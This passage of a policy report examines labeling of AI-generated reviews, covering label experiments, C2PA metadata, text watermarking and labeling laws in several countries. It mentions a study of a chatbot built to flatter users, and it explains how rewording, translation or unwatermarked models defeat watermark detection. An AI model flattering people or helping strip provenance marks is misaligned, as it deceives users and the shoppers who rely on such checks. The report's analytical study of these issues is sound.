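In politics, AI labels have had much less effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about who wrote it. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Almost everyone believed the AI label, yet it changed the messages' effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label, well within the margin of error.

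*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) studied 3,861 people who read a news article. An AI label made the article seem less accurate and lowered readers' interest in the policy it discussed, but did not change their support for that policy.

These results probably do not carry over to reviews. A reader can evaluate an argument about student athletes without knowing who wrote it, but a blender review is useful only if someone used the blender. Gallegos and colleagues note that their messages relied on evidence and logic, and they expect a larger penalty for AI text that imitates a more personal, human voice.

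### Reviews without a label

If some AI content carries a label, readers may assume that unlabeled content is genuine. Researchers have found this effect with images, mostly in news and social media posts.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed people in Germany Instagram-style posts. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI-made images by about 0.27 standard deviations, a modest effect. The labels also raised the perceived authenticity of unlabeled images by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same side effect in experiments with 11,044 people who judged political news posts.

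The gain for each unlabeled item was only about a fifth of the loss for each labeled one, but unlabeled items usually outnumber labeled ones. If the German figures applied to reviews, then on a page where one review in ten had a label, that review would lose 0.27 in perceived authenticity and the other nine would gain about 0.05 each, or nearly 0.5 in total. The page as a whole would look more authentic unless labels covered more than one review in six. This is only a rough illustration, because the gain for unlabeled items probably changes with the share of labeled ones. But it suggests that if labels catch few fakes, they could help the ones they miss more than they hurt the ones they catch.

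Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, examined whether labels on AI-made images help people judge what is true. They asked 1,354 people to rate news posts that combined true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims with labeled AI images. Participants treated the label as a judgment of the claim, although it described only the image. Labels on AI-generated reviews could similarly lead shoppers to trust a dishonest paid review written by a person and doubt an honest buyer's review edited with AI.

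### Which wording informs readers

The wording of a label affects what people infer from it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite earlier research in which people correctly connected "AI generated" with content made by AI, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. A fake review is meant to mislead, so labeling it "AI generated" leaves out what a shopper most needs to know.

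More explicit warnings do not necessarily help. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a chatbot designed to flatter them. Some saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI, and others saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The banners changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Like "results not typical", the warning gave people a reason for doubt but did not show them which answer to doubt or what to believe instead.

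The notices that worked best in these experiments supplied the missing fact. "The average WeightGuard user loses about 10 pounds in three months" gave dieters a number to use instead of the testimonial's, and far fewer of them expected to lose 48 pounds. "Based on a verified in-person experience" told readers that a customer had been there, which removed most of the distrust of AI wording. Knight and colleagues did not test the opposite notice, "not a real customer", but it would also tell readers whether a real customer was involved. An "AI-generated" label leaves this unclear, and readers tend to assume there was no real customer.

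The verified notice restored trust in reviews that readers believed ChatGPT had written. It would work equally well on a review that nobody had checked, which makes it dangerous if misused.

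## Laws that require AI labels and the limits on them

A label can help a shopper only if it is still there when she reads the review. Lawmakers who require labels on AI content rely on visible notices, signed records inside files, and statistical patterns in the wording, none of which works well on a few sentences pasted into a review box.

### How marks stay attached and how they come off

A visible notice is a line such as "AI-generated" that an advertiser, reviewer or review host adds to the content. It shows only that someone chose to add it, and anyone who copies the text can omit the notice. A host that adds its own notice has to rely on what reviewers admit or on detection software that also flags honest customers.

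Signed metadata is a record stored inside a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Google. An image generator that follows the standard attaches a record to each picture of which program made it and when. The record includes a hash, a short code computed from the picture's data, and the generator signs the whole record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature against a public certificate and compute the hash again, which will no longer match if someone has changed the picture.

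A signed metadata record proves who signed it and that nobody has altered the picture since. It does not prove that the record is true, and a missing record proves nothing, because many programs and websites strip metadata from files. Written reviews lose the record because a review box accepts only the text, not the file it came from. Photos attached to reviews could keep the record if the host preserved it, but a signed photo would show that a camera took the picture, not that the photographer owned the product.

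A watermark puts the mark in the wording itself. A language model writes one token at a time, and several choices are often about equally good, such as "loud" or "noisy" to describe a blender. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding token determine which tokens in the model's vocabulary are "green" and which are "red", and the model favors the green ones. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

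If half the vocabulary is green at each step, ordinary text of T tokens should contain about T/2 green tokens. The detector measures how far the actual count, G, exceeds that:

z = (G − T/2) ÷ (√T/2)

Only about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts score 4 or higher by chance. A host that handles millions of reviews needs a threshold about that strict. The table shows how this threshold affects texts of different lengths, assuming for illustration that a watermarked model picks a green token 70 percent of the time.

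| Length of text | Green tokens needed for a score of 4 | Chance of detecting the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 45 tokens (about 33 words) | 36 | 10 percent |
| 100 tokens (about 75 words) | 70 | 55 percent |
| 200 tokens (about 150 words) | 129 | 96 percent |

The average Trustpilot review is as long as the text in the first row. A host could catch about 90 percent of watermarked reviews of that length by lowering the threshold to 28 green tokens, but it would then wrongly flag nearly 7 percent of unwatermarked ones. A stronger preference for green tokens would make detection easier but the writing worse. Short reviews also leave the model few choices of wording, since there are not many ways to say that a parcel arrived on time. Rewording or translating the text weakens the watermark further.

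A detected watermark is good evidence that a particular company's model produced the words, but it is not evidence of whether the customer exists. To check for watermarks, the host needs the key or detection tool of every participating company, and not every company takes part. Google uses a text watermark called SynthID in Gemini. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had developed a text watermark but had not decided whether to release it, partly because it could stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language.

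Watermarks mislead readers when only some chatbots add them. Suppose people use AI to write 1,000 reviews, 900 honest and 100 fake, and most chatbots watermark their text perfectly while a few do not. Honest customers have no reason to care which chatbot they use, so perhaps 810 of their reviews carry the watermark. Sellers who write fake reviews look for a chatbot that doesn't add one, so perhaps only 20 of theirs do. Then 2.4 percent of the watermarked reviews are fake (20 of 830), compared with 47 percent of the AI reviews without a watermark (80 of 170). Models that anyone can download keep this gap open, because the person running the model controls the software that would add the watermark.

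### The laws in December 2026

Lawmakers have placed the duty on different people, and this largely decides whether a review falls under it.

| Law | Start date | Who must label | Is an ordinary written review covered? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's synthetic performer law | June 9, 2026 | Advertisers | No | $1,000, then $5,000 per violation |
| California's AI Transparency Act | August 2, 2026 | Makers of large generators | No | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
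| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | August 2, 2026, with a delay for older generators | Makers of generators, and some publishers | Hidden mark from the generator, but no visible notice | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover |
| China's labeling measures | September 1, 2025 | Generators, platforms and people who post | Probably | Set by other laws |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 22, 2026 | Companies that offer AI services | Only as the service delivers the text | 30 million won, after a grace period |

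### New York's duty to disclose synthetic performers

New York's law requires businesses that produce or create ads for their goods or services to disclose when those ads feature computer-made people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 11, 2025, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026) adds that the law applies to any company whose ads reach New Yorkers, wherever the company is based.

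According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026), the law defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset, made or modified with generative AI or other software, that is meant to give the impression of a human performer in a visual or audiovisual performance but is not recognizable as any actual person. The law does not cover written reviews, because they contain no performance, but it does require a notice when an avatar reads a review aloud in a video ad.

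In New York, the duty to disclose depends on whether an ad contains a synthetic performer, regardless of whether the ad misleads anyone, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026). The 2009 Guides required a notice about actors only if the ad represented that viewers were watching actual consumers. An ad in which a realistic synthetic model silently pours a smoothie therefore needs a label in New York, but the same ad with a human actor does not. This requirement, which the state legislature enacted, is closer to an AI label than anything the FTC required.

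*Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026) lists the law's exemptions: audio ads, ads that use AI only to translate, and ads for films, shows and games that themselves use synthetic performers throughout. The American Association of Advertising Agencies had opposed the bill, arguing that it would burden brands and create uncertainty about compliance. The state's broadcasters welcomed the exemptions but found the definition too broad. The law's strongest supporter was SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, which suggests that the law protects performers' jobs at least as much as it protects shoppers.

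The penalties under New York's law are small. If each ad counts as one violation, an advertiser with 100 unlabeled ads would owe at most $496,000 ($1,000 for the first and $5,000 for each of the other 99), less than a tenth of the $5.3 million maximum for 100 fake reviews under the 2024 Rule. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* says the law gives private parties no express right to sue, which probably leaves enforcement to the state attorney general. After the law took effect, ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* called New York the only state with such a law and said a similar bill was pending in California.

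### California and Europe put the duty on generators

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are available in the state. A 2025 amendment moved its start from January 1 to August 2, 2026. A covered company must embed a hidden disclosure in what its system produces, recording the company's name, the system's version, and the time of creation. It must also let users add a visible notice and offer a free public tool for checking whether its system made a piece of content. State and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

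The act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it does not require disclosure on reviews that a chatbot writes for a shop. From January 1, 2027, the 2025 amendment will require large online platforms to show users the provenance data that comes with content and will bar them from knowingly removing it. These duties may apply to a platform that publishes customers' photos and videos, but the written part of a review will rarely come with such data.

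An older California law, in effect since July 2019, is more relevant to fake reviews. It prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone online while hiding that it is a bot, if the purpose is to deceive the person into buying something or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or nearly all automated, so it could apply to bot profiles that praise a supplement. It doesn't apply to a seller who generates a review with AI and posts it himself.

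One of the two provisions on text in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of AI generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. The rule covers a blender review drafted by a chatbot, but the mark is meant for software to detect and need not be visible to shoppers. The Act also does not require a customer who posts the draft to preserve the mark, or the review site to look for it.

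The duty to put a visible notice on text is much narrower. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An ordinary blender review would not qualify. A review that warned of a dangerous fault might, but customers who use AI for personal, nonprofessional purposes are exempt anyway. Deepfakes also need a visible notice. The Act's definition covers content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events, so it is debatable whether an avatar of a customer who never existed counts as a deepfake.

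Article 50's marking duty does not apply where the software only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's input or its meaning. A chatbot that turns "strong motor, v loud, lid leaks" into a sentence would probably qualify for this exception, but one that turns "good blender" into a paragraph about crushed ice would not. The FTC's 2024 Rule draws a similar line, since invented experience makes a review fake. But the exception depends on whether the output matches what the user typed, not whether the user's notes are true, so a seller who types in made-up notes and has them tidied could avoid the mark.

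Article 50 took effect on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2, 2027, to add machine-readable marks. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a shorter delay, to December 2, 2026. The Commission also had experts prepare a voluntary code of practice on marking and labeling. The first draft, published in December 2025 with a final version planned for mid-2026, called for combining techniques, such as metadata and a watermark, because no single one was good enough. Regulators have had little time to enforce Article 50. They can fine companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face the lower of the two.

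For reviews, Europe's consumer law does more than its AI law. It requires businesses to tell readers whether and how they check that reviewers are real customers, and this duty applies even if a review loses the mark identifying it as AI-generated.

### China and South Korea

China has the broadest law. The Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued its labeling measures in March 2025, and they took effect that September together with a mandatory technical standard. The measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Services that produce humanlike text or realistic media must add a visible label and put a hidden one in the file's metadata.

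To identify AI content that has lost its label, the measures require platforms to check the metadata of uploads. If the metadata shows that AI made the content, the platform must tell readers. If the metadata is missing but the user says AI made the content, the platform must describe it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no metadata or user declaration but the platform finds other traces of AI, it must describe the content as suspected of being AI-generated. People who post AI content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

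An AI-written product review on a Chinese platform therefore probably needs a declaration from the person who posts it, even if she bought the product and told the truth. Pasted text has no metadata, so platforms will depend heavily on that declaration and on their own suspicions. A "suspected" label based on a detector would be applied to many honest customers, for the base-rate reasons set out earlier. AI providers may also supply content without a visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labeling it. The provider must then keep records for at least six months, which could help an investigator trace a fake review.

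China's labeling measures set no fines and leave penalties to other laws. Much of the enforcement goes through platforms. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration announced that platforms had penalized more than 13,000 accounts over unlabeled AI content. The FTC has taken far less action over undisclosed endorsements, but China's approach relies on a degree of state control over platforms that American law would not allow.

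South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users that the output comes from AI. A shop that uses a chatbot to write its ads is only a user, so the act does not require it to label them. Fines can reach 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing them.

To close that gap, the government announced in December 2025 that it would require labels on AI-generated advertisements, make platforms responsible for compliance, and forbid users from removing the labels. It was responding mainly to videos in which invented experts or fake celebrities sold food and drugs. The plan covered photos and videos, so even if fully carried out, it would not apply to the text of an ordinary review. It also depended on amendments to the country's telecommunications law.

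### Bills that would reach reviews

Legislators did not write any of these laws with reviews in mind, and American bills that would cover reviews do so only because they are broad. The clearest example is Representative Ritchie Torres's AI Disclosure Act of 2023, which would have required a fixed disclaimer on everything generative AI produces, including reviews, and treated a missing disclaimer as a violation of an FTC rule. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

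The bill's breadth shows why a general label is a poor way to deal with reviews. The disclaimer would have appeared on the chatbot's output, but the bill left open whether a customer who used that output in a review had to copy the disclaimer too. A bill that required her to copy it would face a constitutional problem that New York's law mostly avoids.

### Labels as compelled speech

A law that makes people say something normally faces strict scrutiny under the First Amendment, and few laws survive it. Courts are more lenient when the government requires a business to add facts to its own advertising. The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. A state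 may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a business's own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

The Court did not require Ohio to survey the public first, because the danger of deception was self-evident. That reasoning probably helps a law about synthetic customers, because viewers who see a face and hear "I lost 50 pounds" will obviously tend to believe that the face belongs to someone who lost weight. It does not help much with a law about AI wording in genuine reviews, because it is far from self-evident that such wording makes readers believe anything false.

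*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) narrowed the lenient standard from *Zauderer*. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics that opposed abortion to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court ruled that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion is a controversial subject. California had also required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no license. The Court ruled that this notice failed even under *Zauderer*, because its justification was purely hypothetical and its burden too great. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word statement in type at least as large, possibly in several languages.

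The length of a label relative to the message also matters for reviews. A two-word label is a light burden on a 40-word testimonial, but a full explanation of how a customer used AI would overwhelm a review that says only "good blender".

A literally true label can also fail in court if it is likely to mislead. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking new lawsuits to enforce California's cancer warning for acrylamide, a chemical that forms when some foods are cooked. The court thought the warning was likely misleading because scientists disagreed about whether eating acrylamide causes cancer in people. Opponents of an "AI-generated" label on reviews could make a similar argument. Knight and colleagues' experiments suggest that readers who see such a label doubt that anyone had the experience described. That doubt would be mistaken if a customer had used AI only to tidy her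 sentences.

The strongest legal objection to requiring a label on all AI-written reviews is that *Zauderer* concerns commercial speech, which includes a seller's testimonial but not an ordinary customer's unpaid review. A law that made such a customer disclose her writing tools would probably face strict scrutiny. The state would have to show that it had no less restrictive way to protect shoppers, but it could instead punish fake reviews or require sites that host reviews to explain how they check them. New York's law avoids this objection by regulating advertisers.

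Courts have so far treated AI disclosure laws differently depending on what they cover:

- In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election content in October 2024. The law let creators of parody avoid liability by adding a label in type as large as the largest text in the video. The judge found that this would fill the whole screen of the plaintiff's parody of Kamala Harris. He struck the law down in August 2025.
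- In *National Retail Federation v. James*, a federal judge in New York upheld a law in October 2025 that makes sellers disclose when an algorithm has set a price using the shopper's personal data. He applied *Zauderer* and found the notice factual and uncontroversial.
- In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, which Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged.

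The New York pricing case is the best precedent for an AI label on advertising, because shoppers learn from the notice that software did something they might have assumed it did not. But the case concerns the seller's own price, which the seller controls completely. The parody case suggests that a label requirement is at risk if the label is too large or the speech is not commercial. None of the three cases decided whether a state may require a label on a true testimonial because AI helped with the wording.

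### The federal campaign against state AI laws

On the day Hochul signed New York's law, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace state AI laws with a light national standard. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. The order told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Labeling laws could be among them, though the order itself doesn't invalidate any.

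The order also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The agency took 202 days, voting 2–0 on July 1 to seek comment on a statement published in the Federal Register as the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

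Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) summarizes the FTC's argument, which starts from consumers' expectations. AI companies have told users, directly and by implication, that their systems try to give accurate and objective answers. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal may therefore deceive users under Section 5, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Honest mistakes caused by the limits of the technology generally do not count as deception. A company can reduce its risk by disclosing the steering clearly, rather than in the terms of service or small print.

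The FTC used Colorado's AI Act as its example. It argued that the act seemed to pressure companies into altering their models' output, and that federal regulation overrides such a law wherever the two conflict. Colorado had already replaced the act on May 14 with a law based mostly on notices.

The comment period on the FTC's proposed statement closed on July 31, and the FTC had not adopted it by late November. If the FTC does adopt it, the statement will be guidance like the 2009 Guides, without the force of law.

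Much of the published criticism concerns the claim to override state law. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia, argued that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law displaces a state's. The FTC had conceded that the FTC Act doesn't expressly override state law. The attorneys general contrasted the Act with the cigarette labeling law, in which Congress explicitly barred states from adding their own health requirements to cigarette ads.

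The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that it has no authority to preempt state law. TechFreedom (2026), which rarely agrees with EPIC, had made a similar point in March, writing that Section 5 "preempts no state law" by its terms.

The conflict theory also has a problem, because state and federal law conflict in the strict sense only if a company can't obey both. Under the proposed statement, a company could follow a state's law and still satisfy the FTC by disclosing the law's effect on its outputs. A court could still find that a state law obstructs a federal purpose, but Congress's purpose in Section 5 was to prevent deception, and a law requiring an honest notice does not obstruct that.

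Other critics focused on free speech. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares steering a model to editing, which the First Amendment protects, and notes that the FTC declined in 2004 to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" as false advertising. The ACLU (2026) took the more moderate position that some uses of AI models are protected speech and others are not. That distinction suits reviews, since the Constitution protects an honest buyer's opinion but not a review from a customer the advertiser invented.

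Techdirt also complained that the FTC had not identified a single deceived consumer. The 2009 revision of the Guides at least relied on consumer tests of "results not typical" disclaimers. A future commission could use the July theory to argue that an unlabeled AI review deceives readers because they assume a human wrote every review, but it too would lack an identified deceived consumer.

The proposed statement does not directly threaten New York's or California's labeling laws, which add information without changing the content of a model's answers. A state law requiring text watermarks would be a slightly harder case because a watermark changes the model's wording, though replacing a word with a synonym, such as "loud" with "noisy", does not make an answer less accurate.

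Congress is more likely to settle the matter. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would preserve general laws and rules for businesses that use AI, so a duty on advertisers to disclose synthetic performers would probably survive. An outline Trahan published in November would give states more room by letting them keep any law more protective than the federal one.

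### What a federal label rule would have to show

The FTC could revise its Guides at any time to recommend labels on some AI testimonials, much as it recommended in 2009 that bloggers disclose free samples. A binding rule would have to go through the same slow process as the 2024 Rule, and courts could set it aside if substantial evidence did not support it. The FTC Act lets the agency require a disclosure to prevent a deceptive practice, but the agency has to identify that practice first.

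To require labels on genuine reviews with AI wording, the FTC would need consumer tests. It could show people unlabeled, honest reviews that customers had polished with AI and ask what they believed about the reviewers. The test would have to separate dislike of AI wording from the suspicion that nobody had used the product, because that suspicion seems to explain most of readers' distrust. The agency would also have to show that any false belief affected what people bought.

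Next, the agency would have to show that the practice is widespread. Hosts' counts of suspected AI reviews would not be enough, because they include honest reviews as well as fakes. For the 2024 Rule, the FTC was able to cite court cases in which companies invented customers. It has no comparable cases in which a true review deceived people because software helped write it.

The label would need testing too. The FTC could compare "AI-generated" with "not a real customer" and "verified purchase", and measure whether each leads readers to more accurate beliefs. Testing would help the FTC meet its own requirements and those of the First Amendment, since a label that misleads people about honest reviews would be hard to defend as purely factual. The FTC would also have to consider the harm to customers who gave up on writing a review because of the label, or whose reviews readers unfairly ignored.

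Congress could skip some of these steps by writing the duty into a statute, as New York's legislature did, but the First Amendment would still apply. The easiest rule to defend would require advertisers to disclose when a person on screen does not exist. It would not apply to customers or to sentences written with the help of software. Publishing a written testimonial from a customer who does not exist is already banned.
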